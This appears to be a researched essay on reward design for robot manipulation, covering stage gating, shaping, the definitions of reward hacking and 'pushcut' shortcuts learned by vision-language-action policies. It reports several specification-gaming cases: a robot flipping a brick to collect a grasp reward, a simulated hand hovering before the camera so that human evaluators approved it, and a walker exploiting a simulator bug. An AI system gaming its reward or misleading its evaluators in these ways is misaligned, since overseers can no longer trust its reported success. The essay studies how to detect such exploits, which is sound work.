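Strict gating does change the optimum. The reward for pushing falls from 0.602 to 0 while grasping still earns 0.520, so grasping becomes optimal without any bonus to tune. This is the desired result if the designer needs the cube carried, but if only the cube's final position matters, the robot gives up the faster route with no benefit.

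If the cube is replaced with a playing card that the gripper cannot pick up from the table, but pushing still works 90% of the time, an outcome reward gives pushing 0.602 as before. Under strict gating, the best available return is 0. A robot that pushes the card into the circle earns the same as one that stands still, so training does not favor either behavior.

That result assumes the robot cannot make the card graspable. It might be able to slide the card to the edge of the table and pinch the overhanging part. *Grasp-Oriented Non-Prehensile Manipulation via Learning a Graspability Field* (2026) trains policies for this kind of preparation, using a potential that rises as the object nears a graspable position. If the robot grasped the card at step 60 and delivered it at step 100 with probability 0.95, it would earn 0.348. Strict gating allows this route because the pushing comes before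 the grasp, but it gives no reward for the preparation and still rules out the more valuable direct push.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2000) describes a method in which a programmer divides a task into subtasks and the robot learns a policy for each. He warns that this division may exclude the best policy overall. He calls a policy hierarchically optimal if it achieves the highest cumulative reward among all policies consistent with the given hierarchy. With the stages reach, grasp, lift, carry and place, the best policy overall pushes the cube, while the hierarchically optimal one carries it. A MAXQ hierarchy makes some policies impossible to express. Strict gating is a little different, because the robot can still push the cube but earns nothing for it.

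MAXQ is designed to meet a weaker standard, recursive optimality. Each subtask's policy must be the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks it calls, but it need not suit whatever comes next. Dietterich illustrates this with a robot that must leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room, with a reward of -1 per move. Both doors count equally as exits in the subtask of leaving the room, so the robot takes the nearer one. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower, so the robot sometimes takes the lower door when the upper one would make the whole trip shorter.

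A grasping stage trained on its own can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the robot could also grip the cube loosely at step 15, five steps sooner, but would then have only a 0.70 probability of delivering it at step 55.

| Policy | What the robot does | Return from the outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall | Pushes | 0.602 |
| Hierarchically optimal | Takes the firm grip, then carries | 0.520 |
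| Recursively optimal, if the grasping stage rewards only speed | Takes the loose grip, then carries | 0.403 |

Dietterich's remedy for the maze is to score each door by how many moves remain after it. For the cube, the designer would score each grip by how well the carry goes afterwards. A single policy trained on the return of the whole episode doesn't need this correction, because a loose grip already lowers its expected final reward. Strict gating therefore keeps such a policy from learning the push, but the policy can still learn the firm grip.

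Dietterich accepts the risk of a worse optimum because the programmer's knowledge leaves fewer policies to search. In his experiments, MAXQ learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, provided that each subtask could ignore irrelevant parts of the scene. He also reports Sutton, Precup and Singh's result that, in a related method, learning converges to the best policy overall if the robot can choose basic movements as well as the programmer's routines. The routines may then slow learning, however.

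### Whether training finds the better route

The returns above are for fully trained policies. An untrained robot has to find a route by trial and error before it can learn what return that route earns. Random movements may knock a cube across a table, but they seldom grip, lift and carry it. Even at a discount factor of 0.999, where grasping earns a higher return, a robot trained on an outcome reward may discover the push and never try anything else.

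An agent trained without shaping rewards may also fail to learn the task. Wang and colleagues trained agents on a grid puzzle in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% of the time with rewards that a language model wrote and then revised after short test runs. Those rewards were not guaranteed to preserve the optimum, but preserving it is of little use if the agent never reaches it.

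Potential-based shaping also affects learning, even though it doesn't change the ranking of policies. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proves that shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of each action's value. A high potential for holding the cube therefore makes an untrained robot act as if its value estimate for grasping were already high. The robot may learn to grasp first and, if it stops exploring too soon, keep grasping even though pushing would earn more reward. The theorem of Ng and colleagues does not rule this out, because it doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy.

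Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much learning can differ between rewards with essentially the same optimum. Their agent had to cross a small grid divided by a line of lava, seeing only the squares near it. A potential based on the length of the actual path sped up learning, while one based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit and more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training. Both potentials were negative until the episode ended, so stepping into the lava brought an immediate positive reward as the potential jumped to zero. In a version with a wall instead of lava and a narrower view, some runs with the path-based potential got stuck in loops and never learned. All 20 runs failed with a bonus that rewarded getting closer without penalizing moving away. These are grid puzzles, so the size of the effects may not carry over to robot arms.

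In manipulation, the cancellation can be a problem. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), which learns robot rewards from a few demonstrations, notes that a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment gets almost the same return as one that never grasped it. The paper adds a potential for milestones already reached, so that a late failure does not erase earlier progress, and proves that this addition does not change the optimum. Grześ's condition still matters because, if an episode ends with the milestone credit intact, the return depends on how far the robot got, and a large enough credit could again make grasping earn more reward than pushing.

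The invented probabilities are also for a single table. At a discount factor of 0.99, pushing has a higher expected return than grasping only if its success probability is above about 0.78. Training on a mix of smooth and rough tables could lower that probability enough to make grasping the better route, even if the reward stays the same.

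## How to tell an acceptable shortcut from an exploit

A robot that pushes the cube into the circle because pushing earns the most reward has done what its training encouraged, but this doesn't determine whether the designer should accept the result. Researchers disagree about how to decide that.

### What or how

Sutton and Barto argue in *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that a reward should specify what the agent is to achieve, not how. In chess, for example, a program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game, so it should be rewarded for winning instead. They would put knowledge of how to do the task into the initial policy or value estimates. On this view, a reward for moving a cube should not depend on whether the robot grasps it, and sliding the cube is an acceptable solution.

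The rule is hard to apply when it is unclear whether the grasp is part of the desired result or only a method of achieving it. Grasping a cube is only a method if someone wants the cube in a circle, but it is part of the result if they want the robot to hold the cube while opening a drawer.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind blog post, defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The post describes a robot finding a loophole as a good sign for a researcher testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm has found a new way to reach the objective, but as a problem for someone who wants the job done. It attributes that problem to the specification, not the algorithm.

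Krakovna and colleagues place welcome and unwelcome surprises on a spectrum and say that there is no objective way to distinguish them. Their examples are move 37, a welcome surprise that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol and no expert had expected, and the flipped brick, an unwelcome one. They also point out that a strong algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss, so a reward that worked with one training method can fail with a better one.

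### A definition that needs a second reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, represent the designer's intention as a reward function of its own. The proxy reward is the one used in training, and the true reward is the one that measures what the designer wants. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward. For a given environment and set of policies, the two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

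J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable over a set of policies if switching from some policy π in the set to another, π′, raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no two policies in the set meet this condition, the rewards are unhackable, even if some policies tie under either reward.

The invented cube example has two policies, pushing and carrying. With a discount factor of 0.99, an outcome reward gives them 0.602 and 0.520, and strict gating gives them 0 and 0.520. Whether either design is hackable depends on what the designer wants:

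| What the designer wants | True return from pushing | True return from carrying | Outcome reward | Strict gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cube in the circle, the sooner the better | 0.602 | 0.520 | Unhackable | Hackable |
| The cube carried to the circle | 0 | 0.520 | Hackable | Unhackable |
| The cube in the circle as often as possible, at any speed | 0.90 | 0.95 | Hackable | Unhackable |

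The robot, the table and the reward code are the same in every row, and only the true reward changes. Designers usually have not written down the true reward. If they had, they could train on it, or at least use it to score the finished policy. The definition therefore gives "exploit" a precise meaning but does not provide a way to detect one. Strict gating can be hackable too, as the first row shows.

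A proxy reward can leave out parts of a task and still be safe. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. One that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Their rule of thumb is that omissions are harmless if all the omitted details together matter less than any single detail the proxy includes. So a reward for moving a cube can ignore faint scratches on the table if the owner cares much more about the cube.

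These safe cases are fragile, however. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions partly at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank the policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equally. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. If two rewards weight these frequencies differently and the policy can adjust the frequencies slightly in any direction, some adjustment will raise one return and lower the other.

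*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, with a correction, a result of Skalse and colleagues for finite sets of policies. Apart from a degenerate case, such a set always has some unhackable proxy that neither copies the true ranking nor treats all policies alike. But a neural network whose weights vary continuously is closer to the unrestricted case, so almost any staged reward will be hackable in this sense. The label then applies to the rewards behind both the slid cube and the flipped brick, so it does not help to tell the two apart. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, since it counts any pair of policies, including pairs that training might never produce.

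Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It compares the trained robot with a reference policy, such as an existing controller that does the job acceptably. It applies only to proxy rewards that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if its best policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference controller carries the cube and the correlation holds. A robot that learned to push the cube when trained on an outcome reward would be hacking if the designer wanted the cube carried, or delivered as often as possible, but not if the designer wanted it delivered soon. This standard is more practical because it requires comparison with only one known policy, but it still requires a true reward.

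### How the brick came to be upside down

In the brick-stacking experiments, Popov and colleagues gave the robot a reward of 0.125 for each time step in which its fingers were around the first brick, 0.25 when it had grasped that brick, and 1 when the brick was on top of the second one. They inferred the grasp from the brick's height, which they measured at its underside in one version. Krakovna and colleagues write in *Specification gaming* that the robot was rewarded for the height of the underside, which sounds as if a higher brick earned more. One of them apparently corrected this in a reply to a comment on a LessWrong copy of the post. The robot received a fixed reward once the underside was more than 3 cm up.

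The robot could raise the brick's underside by turning the brick over on the table, and this was enough to earn the grasping reward. Stacking the brick upside down on the other one would have raised the underside further, but according to the reply, this would have been harder and would have earned the same shaping reward.

The flip was probably not the behaviour with the highest return. If the faulty reward gave the same amounts as the published one, a robot that flipped the brick immediately and left it there would have earned at most 0.25 × 150 = 37.5 per episode, or 75 with the smooth term for bringing the first brick near the second. Popov and colleagues report that policies with an average return above 100 stacked the bricks reliably. Skalse and colleagues likewise note that known cases of reward hacking are not always optimal under the proxy reward. Working out the best policy in advance,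 as in the cube example, might therefore have failed to predict the flip.

Popov and colleagues do not describe the repair, but their published reward uses the height of the brick above the table. Measuring that height at the brick's centre would remove the loophole without a gate or an extra stage, because the centre is at about the same height whichever way up the brick lies.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller test for the stack. The top face of the first brick should be above its bottom face, and the bottom face should line up with the top face of the second brick. The published test checks only whether a point near the centre of the first brick is inside a small box above the second, so an upside-down brick balanced in the right place might count as stacked.

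### Five questions about a skipped stage

Without a written true reward, a designer can still ask about the parts of it that matter most when a robot skips a stage:

1. Is the final state the wanted one, when measured independently of the reward?
2. Is the skipped stage part of the request, or only a means to the result?
3. Does a later step need the skipped stage?
4. Does the route still work when conditions change?
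5. Does the route cause damage or use excessive force?

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments, shows one way to answer the question about the final state. Each environment uses a reward to train the agent and a separate performance function, hidden from the agent, to evaluate whether it behaves as intended. For a robot arm, the equivalent could be a separate program that checks the recorded positions of the objects after each episode. This program should not reuse the reward's measurements. A second check based on the height of the brick's underside would also have accepted the flip, while a photograph of the table would have revealed it.

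Human observers are not always independent either. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case from Christiano and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Human Preferences* (2017), in which a simulated hand was trained to grasp an object using a reward model learned from human feedback. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved the behaviour, and the reward model learned to reward it. Rechecking the same camera view with the same people would have repeated the error. A second camera angle or the simulator's contact data would have shown that the hand was not grasping the object.

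The wording of an instruction sometimes shows whether the skipped stage is part of the request. "Pick up the cube and put it in the circle" mentions a grasp, while "put the cube in the circle" does not. But people often describe a method without caring about it. Popov and colleagues describe their task as picking up one brick and stacking it on another, while Krakovna and colleagues describe the desired outcome of the same task as one brick on top of the other. A robot that somehow pushed the first brick up onto the second would satisfy only Krakovna and colleagues' description. A designer can ask whether the person would still want the grasp if the object were already in place, as someone testing a new gripper would but someone tidying a table would not.

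### When a later step needs the grasp

*HANDFUL* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which skipping or losing the grasp defeats the purpose. A four-fingered robot hand grasps a block and, while still holding it, must push another object, press a button, twist a knob, open a drawer or pick up a second object. An empty hand could open the drawer just as well, so the drawer's position is not enough to tell whether the robot succeeded. In simulation, Foong and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if the block is also off the table and every finger assigned to hold it is within 7 cm of its centre, because the hand might otherwise open the drawer but drop the block.

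This requirement greatly changes the reported results. Foong and colleagues ran 15 trials of each task on a real robot, 75 in all. The robot completed the second task in 61 trials, but in 27 of those it failed to keep hold of the block. The success rate is 81% if only the second task counts and 45% if both do. These drops are not exploits, because the training rewarded the robot for keeping hold of the block. The robot was also replaying movements recorded in simulation and could not correct a slipping grip.

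Training can lead a robot to neglect the grasp too. Foong and colleagues compared policies trained separately on the grasp and the second task with a single policy trained on the whole task. The single policy's reward changed from one phase to the next according to the time step, whether or not the hand was holding anything, so the second phase wasn't gated on a grasp. In simulation, the single policy succeeded 32% of the time at pushing an object, 10% at pressing a button, and never at the other three tasks. The separately trained policies succeeded 62% to 79% of the time. Foong and colleagues observed that the single policy often pursued the second task without having learned a stable grasp. The comparison slightly favors the separately trained policies, because they started the second task with the block already in hand. But the grasping policies succeeded about 95% of the time, so this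 can't account for most of the difference.

A later step may also need a particular kind of grasp. In another version, where Foong and colleagues did not assign separate fingers to the two tasks, the hand never picked up a second object while holding the first, apparently because it had too few fingers and too little space left. Popov and colleagues' rewards for reaching and grasping similarly produced a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. In both cases, a stage indicator for grasping would have been true even though the grasp was useless for the next step.

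### Changed conditions and excessive force

Some shortcuts depend on a feature of the training environment that will be missing when the robot is deployed. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead exploited a simulator bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. This would fail on any real floor. Sliding a cube relies on ordinary physics and will work on many real tables, but not all.

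To test whether pushing the cube is an acceptable shortcut, a designer can change the friction, the cube's weight or the shape of the surface and compare pushing with carrying under each change. Carrying needs testing too, because a heavier or more slippery cube might fall from the gripper. In the last stage of training, Foong and colleagues varied the mass of objects between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal value, and the friction coefficient between 0.1 and 0.5. A designer could test with similar ranges, provided that they cover the conditions in which the robot will work. Failure on a surface that the robot will never encounter is not a good reason to reject a shortcut.

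Damage is easy to miss because most success predicates check only where things end up, but a simulator can also report contact forces. When the hand in HANDFUL pushes an object, the reward falls by 4 at each time step in which the hand or the held block presses on the table, and by a further amount that grows with the force. For the button task, Foong and colleagues also added a condition to the success predicate that fails the attempt if the hand touches the guard around the button. Penalties suit contact that is merely undesirable, because a robot can make up for them by earning more reward elsewhere. Contact that nobody would accept is better handled by a condition, since no amount of other reward can make up for failing it.

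### The questions applied to four cases

In the two cube cases below, the instruction is to put the cube in the circle, and nothing follows.

| Case | Final state | Skipped stage requested? | Needed by a later step? | Changed conditions | Damage or force | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped brick | Wrong: the brick is upside down on the table | Descriptions of the task differ | Yes, for stacking | Never achieves the result | None reported | Exploit |
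| Slid cube, flat table | Right | No | No | Fails on rough or cluttered tables | Little, if the cube and table are sturdy | Acceptable where tables are flat and clear |
| Slid cube, raised rim | Wrong: the cube stops at the rim | No | Yes, to clear the rim | Already fails here | Possible, if the robot keeps pushing | Failure, or an exploit if the reward favours it |
| Hand in front of the camera | Wrong: the hand is not holding the object | Yes, the grasp is the task | No later step | Fails from another camera angle | None reported | Exploit |

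With the raised rim, whether the push is an exploit depends on the reward, as it did for the empty gripper that travelled to the plate. If the robot earns a reward only when the cube is at rest inside the circle, it has failed. If it also earns a reward at every step for having the cube near the circle, it can keep collecting that reward at the rim, so the push is an exploit.

### When the answers conflict

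A wrong final state is enough to reject the flipped brick and the hovering hand, regardless of the other answers. If the final state is right but another answer counts against the route, the decision requires judgement.

Sliding a cube across a flat table is one such case, because it gives the right result but depends on the surface. A factory that uses one smooth bench can accept the slide for its speed. A company that sells robots for homes probably can't, since it doesn't control the tables. The questions about changed conditions and damage can also favour different routes. Carrying a glass vase would get it over a rim but might break it if the grip slipped, whereas sliding would keep it on the table.

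A shortcut can also achieve the requested result without following the requested method. Suppose a person tells the robot to pick up the playing card, which the gripper cannot lift, and put it in the circle. Pushing the card there is fine if the person mentioned picking it up only out of habit, but not if they wanted to keep it from rubbing against the table. The robot's designer cannot tell what the person meant from the card's final position and would have to ask.

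Who decides whether a shortcut is acceptable depends on what the robot is for. In a benchmark, the published rules determine what counts as success, so a team whose robot slides the cube within those rules has solved the task. This corresponds to the algorithm researcher's perspective in Krakovna and colleagues' post. For a robot in use, the people who rely on the result and would bear the cost of any damage decide. They might reject a policy that scored perfectly on the benchmark, without either they or the benchmark team being mistaken.

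It is better to make these decisions before training, because a designer who waits until a policy works may be tempted to accept whatever it does. Deciding early also helps the designer see what to change. If the grasp is part of the request, or a later step needs it, the success predicate should include it. If the designer is worried that sliding will fail on other tables, training on more varied tables addresses that directly, and the robot can still slide the cube where that works. Some exploits will still be surprising because, as Krakovna and colleagues note, the faulty assumptions behind them often involve details the designer never thought of. Someone therefore also has to watch the trained robot.

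## What robots learn when the order is left open

When the reward leaves the order of stages open, a robot may learn a strategy that nobody demonstrated. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent example in *SimpleVLA-RL*. They trained a VLA to imitate demonstrations that all included a grasp, then trained it further with an outcome reward. During this further training, the VLA began to push some objects to their targets without grasping them, a behaviour they call "pushcut", for push-driven shortcut.

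### From grasping to pushing

The tasks come from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. In "move can pot", the robot must move a can next to a pot. In "place A2B left" and "place A2B right", it must put one object to the left or right of another. The demonstrations follow a fixed sequence of grasping, moving and placing. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task. They trained each policy to imitate 1,000 demonstrations, then trained it further with the outcome reward in 1,000 simulated scenes, and tested it in 100 new scenes.

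In each practice scene the policy makes eight attempts, choosing its actions partly at random. An attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The training program then compares each attempt with the whole group of eight:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one attempt succeeds by grasping the can, one succeeds by pushing it, and six fail. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes actions more likely when their advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative, so it encourages the push as much as the grasp. Under strict gating, the push would have earned 0, its advantage would have been about −0.38, and training would have discouraged it.

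Li, Zuo and colleagues consider it crucial that grasping and pushing earn the same reward on completion. They argue that this leaves the policy free to explore, so it can discover effective solutions that nobody expected. They compare the result to the "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that developed new ways of reasoning when its developers rewarded only correct answers.

The argument is right at least in that the push could hardly have spread if training had penalised it. But Li, Zuo and colleagues did not train a comparison policy with a reward for grasping, and some of their other choices also encourage a policy to depart from the demonstrated method. They sampled actions more randomly than usual during practice. They let the probability of an unlikely action rise by up to 28% in one update, where the usual limit is 20%. They also left out a common penalty for drifting from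 the starting policy, which in this case grasped. On a set of long LIBERO tasks, the extra randomness and the looser limit each raised the success rate by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, and dropping the penalty helped slightly. It is unknown whether the robot would still have learned to push without these changes.

It is also unclear why pushing became more common relative to grasping. Li, Zuo and colleagues call it more efficient, but their reward has no discounting and no time penalty, so a quick success receives the same reward as a slow one. Speed could still matter indirectly. Each attempt has a step limit, which a slow grasp might exceed. The training formula also averages over the actions within an attempt, so each action in a short success has more influence than each action in a long one. Alternatively, pushing may have succeeded more often, in which case training would favour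 it regardless of speed.

### How much of the improvement came from pushing

The success rate at moving the can rose from 28.1% after imitation to 61.2% after reinforcement learning. For placing an object on the left, it rose from 37.5% to 45.3%, and for placing the object on the right, from 28.7% to 37.5%. These figures count every success, whichever route the robot took.

Li, Zuo and colleagues do not report what share of the successes were pushes or how long a push took, and they do not test how well pushing held up when conditions changed. Their evidence for pushcut is their own observation, illustrated with pictures from two of the tasks. A simulator records every contact, so they could easily have counted the grasps over the 100 test scenes.

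The success rates can't replace that count. Among the twelve RoboTwin 2.0 tasks in the main results, placing an object on the left improved the least. Lifting a pot improved from 10.1% to 64.1%, and handing over a microphone from 45.3% to 89.2%. A robot can hardly do either by pushing objects across a table, so training on an outcome reward can evidently make a policy much better at grasping too. Some of the improvement with the can may therefore have come from better grasps.

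Li, Zuo and colleagues provide slight further evidence from an experiment that repeated the training on five tasks with policies that had imitated only 100 demonstrations. The table shows success rates before and after reinforcement learning, with the gain in percentage points.

| Task | After 100 demonstrations | After 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Move can pot | 9.4% → 51.6% (+42.2) | 28.1% → 61.2% (+33.1) |
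| Place A2B left | 7.8% → 25.0% (+17.2) | 37.5% → 45.3% (+7.8) |
| Place A2B right | 7.8% → 27.2% (+19.4) | 28.7% → 37.5% (+8.8) |
| Place phone on stand | 10.1% → 18.8% (+8.7) | 17.1% → 39.6% (+22.5) |
| Pick up two bottles | 1.2% → 4.3% (+3.1) | 29.7% → 68.3% (+38.6) |

The weaker policies gained more than the stronger ones on the three tasks where pushing can work, and less on the two that require lifting. This may be because a clumsy robot can find a push by accident, for example by knocking the can towards the pot during a failed grasp, but won't put a phone on a stand that way. Five tasks are too few to establish this, and Li, Zuo and colleagues neither draw this conclusion nor say which routes the weaker policies used.

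### A policy that never succeeds

The same experiment included a VLA that had imitated no demonstrations of these tasks. It succeeded in 0% of attempts on all five tasks both before and after reinforcement learning. When all eight attempts at a scene fail, their rewards are identical and every advantage is zero, so the policy has nothing to learn from. The training program discards such groups, along with groups in which every attempt succeeds.

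Li, Zuo and colleagues add that improvements are negligible when the starting success rate is below about 5%. A rough calculation shows why. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 1.2%, as with the bottles after 100 demonstrations, only about 9% of groups of eight contain any success. At 28.1%, the starting rate for the can after 1,000 demonstrations, about 93% do.

Popov and colleagues ran into the same problem with the bricks. The VLA overcame it by first imitating demonstrations of grasping, which brought it close enough to the can to succeed at all. Once it had pushed the can, the open reward let it adopt pushing instead of the demonstrated sequence.

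### Objects that the robot cannot grasp where they lie

The robot with the can could have succeeded without pushing it. In other experiments, the object starts in a position that rules out a direct grasp, so the robot has to push, tip or slide it first. Success in these experiments is stronger evidence that a robot can discover such movements without a reward for them.

Zhou and Held (2022), in *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity*, trained a simulated arm to grasp large flat objects lying in a bin. "Extrinsic dexterity" means using the surroundings, such as a wall, to do with a simple gripper what might otherwise take a hand with many fingers. The gripper cannot take these objects from above. It has to grip them from the side, but while the object lies flat, part of the gripper would have to be below the surface it is lying on. The reward at each step is

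reward = αD + β(P₁ + P₂ + … + P₆)

Here D is the difference in position and angle between the gripper's current pose and the desired grasp. The P terms come from six points on an imaginary gripper placed at the desired grasp. Any point below the surface adds a penalty equal to its depth. The weights α and β set how much each part counts. The formula contains no term for pushing, the wall or the order of stages. An attempt succeeds if the gripper ends within a set distance and angle of the desired grasp. The gripper then closes.

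The policy learned to press one finger against the side of the object, push the object against the wall of the bin until it turned, and then move into the grasp. With one desired grasp and fixed physics, it reached a success rate of 100% within 4,000 simulated episodes. Zhou and Held then removed parts of the setup to see which ones mattered:

- Without walls, the policy never succeeded, and it pushed the object off the table.
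- Without the penalty for points below the surface, it succeeded less often. It sometimes lifted the object with the wrong finger and then could not get it between the two.
- With a sparse reward that only marked success or failure, it learned much more slowly.

The reward therefore did guide the robot. Through the penalty, Zhou and Held in effect rewarded an intermediate result, freeing the side of the object, without prescribing the movement that achieves it. Earlier work on such tasks had usually trained the preparation and the grasp as two separate stages.

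Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation Skills via Privileged Action*, included no reward term for the preparation. They kept the simulator IsaacGym's reward for ordinary lifting, which has terms for bringing the gripper to the object, lifting it, bringing it to the goal and succeeding, plus a penalty for jerky motion. The object was a 15 × 10 × 6 cm box, and the gripper opened to only 8 cm, so it could grasp the box only across its 6 cm thickness. The table blocked that grasp while the box lay flat. A policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, moved the gripper to the centre of the box and kept it there, because that position minimised the distance between gripper and box.

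To get past this, Mao and colleagues changed the physics early in training. What they call privileged actions are actions that only a simulator can allow:

- At first the gripper can pass through the table, to a depth of up to 30 cm. Each time the success rate exceeds 70%, the training program reduces this depth by 10 cm.
- Once the table is solid again, the policy can apply a virtual sideways force to the box. The box responds only if the gripper is near it and moving at a similar velocity. These limits are so loose at the start that they hardly restrict anything, and each further success tightens them by 10%. It takes 26 such reductions to reach the final setting.
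- In the last phase the physics is normal and the robot has only its gripper.

The trained robot pushed the box to the edge of the table, gripped the part that stuck out and lifted it. When the box lay at an awkward angle, the robot turned it first. Mao and colleagues then put low walls around the table, which blocked this solution. Trained there with the same reward, the robot learned to tip the box up against its own base and grasp it from the side. The average total reward was about 23,400 on the open table and 21,700 with the walls, while ordinary PPO averaged 65 and 52. Mao and colleagues don't give success rates for either task.

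In the same way, a robot hand learned to pick up scissors by pushing them to the table edge. Mao and colleagues tested what each phase contributed to this task. The policy never found a solution without the virtual force, and it learned more slowly and ended with a lower reward without the permeable table. The reward was the same in every version, so leaving the route open was not enough, and the robot also needed help discovering the push.

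Relaxing the physics also created a shortcut. If the gripper can sink through the table, so can the arm, and Mao and colleagues warn that the robot may learn to lift the box with its arm, which is useless once the table is solid. To prevent this, they limited the depth and raised the table gradually.

A robot that pushes before it grasps may also be following the designer's order. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Pushing and Grasping Objects from Ungraspable Poses*, trained an arm to push flat objects to the edge of a table and grasp the overhanging part. Mao and colleagues' robot found this solution by itself, but here the designers had worked out that pushing was necessary and made it a stage in a fixed schedule. The robot pushes for 144 steps, moves along a planned path for 48, looks for a good grip for 84, and closes the gripper and lifts for the last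 44. The reward includes 1 for getting the object to a suitable overhang, −1 for letting it fall or nearly fall, and 5 for a successful lift.

### Starting from many different states

The experiments so far got the robot to its first successes through demonstrations, an informative penalty or altered physics. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, changed where episodes begin. A reset is the state in which the simulator starts an episode, and their method, OmniReset, draws on four kinds:

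- The object lies on the table and the gripper is somewhere else in the workspace.
- The gripper is at or near a possible grasp on the object, either open or closed.
- The object is in mid-air, in a firm grip.
- The object is at or near its goal, with the gripper beside it.

Popov and colleagues took such starting states from an existing controller, whereas OmniReset generates them automatically once the user specifies the object to be moved, its possible goals and the robot's workspace. OmniReset does not link the four kinds of starting state in any order, so the policy has to learn which ones help it reach the goal.

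Yin and colleagues use one reward with the same weights for all tasks. It has positive terms for success, for bringing the object closer to its goal and for having the gripper near the object, and penalties for abrupt or unsafe motion. The two closeness terms make it more than an outcome reward. But it is permissive, because no term tests for a grasp or depends on an earlier stage.

With this reward, the robot learned different methods for different tasks. To screw a leg into a table, it picked the leg up, pressed it against the tabletop to get a better grip and twisted it into the hole. To put a drawer into a cabinet, it repeatedly flipped the drawer and then pushed it in, without gripping it firmly. Some training episodes began with the drawer already in the gripper, so the robot had plenty of experience of holding it and can't have settled on pushing merely because it never came across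 a grasp. However, Yin and colleagues did not train a policy to grasp the drawer for comparison, so any advantage of pushing is unknown.

In simulation, policies given the exact positions of all objects succeeded in 95% of attempts at the peg insertion task, 94% at the table leg task and 90% at the drawer task. Yin and colleagues also trained three other methods on 100 successful demonstrations each. These made some progress when the object always started in nearly the same place, but struggled when it could start anywhere in a wide area. OmniReset needs a lot of computing power. With fewer simulations running in parallel, the policy learned to finish the task from states near the goal but not to do the whole task.

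### Whether pushed solutions hold up

The experiments with the can barely test whether the new route, which skips a stage, still works when conditions change.

An older study gave some support to the suspicion that movements a robot discovers on its own are fragile. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated five-fingered hand to move a ball, turn a pen, open a door and use a hammer. Some policies learned from shaped rewards alone. Others first imitated 25 demonstrations, then continued with reinforcement learning and an extra term that kept them close to the demonstrations. The policies trained with demonstrations moved more like people and worked better when properties of the objects changed. Rajeswaran and colleagues describe the movements learned from rewards alone as idiosyncratic,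 and think that human habits in the demonstrations steered the other policies towards sturdier strategies.

That comparison is nearly a decade old and used only simulation. It also concerns the source of the policy's movements, not the choice between pushing and grasping, so a policy without demonstrations may have grasped the ball badly rather than pushed it. The VLA that learned to push the can falls between the two groups, since it began with demonstrations but nothing required it to follow them afterwards.

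More recent results from Li, Zuo and colleagues point the other way, though they concern new tasks rather than changed physics. They took a VLA that had imitated one demonstration per task, trained it further on nine of the ten tasks in a LIBERO set, either by more imitation or with an outcome reward, and tested it on the tenth. They repeated this with nine different held-out tasks. More imitation often reduced success on the held-out task to zero. The outcome reward improved it in every case, for example from 43.3% to 71.8% on a task that involved picking up a bowl. So training that leaves the route open doesn't necessarily make a policy narrower. But these results, too, don't show whether a pushed solution is more fragile than a grasped one.

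A direct test would take one task that a robot can do either way, train one policy to push and another to grasp, and try both with different friction, with clutter in the way and on a real robot. No such comparison published since 2025 has come to light. Some studies come close:

- *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) transfers policies from simulation to a real arm, with varied friction during training. It covers both lifting a cube and pushing a T-shaped block, but as separate tasks with separate goals. A difference in success between them would reflect the tasks as much as the routes.
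- *Physics-informed Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning under Hybrid Contact Dynamics* (2026) evaluates a pick-and-place policy in 20 episodes on a real robot. In one of the successful episodes the robot slid the object along the table. In one of the failures it got stuck in mid-air before placing the object. The success rates are not divided by route, so these are single examples.
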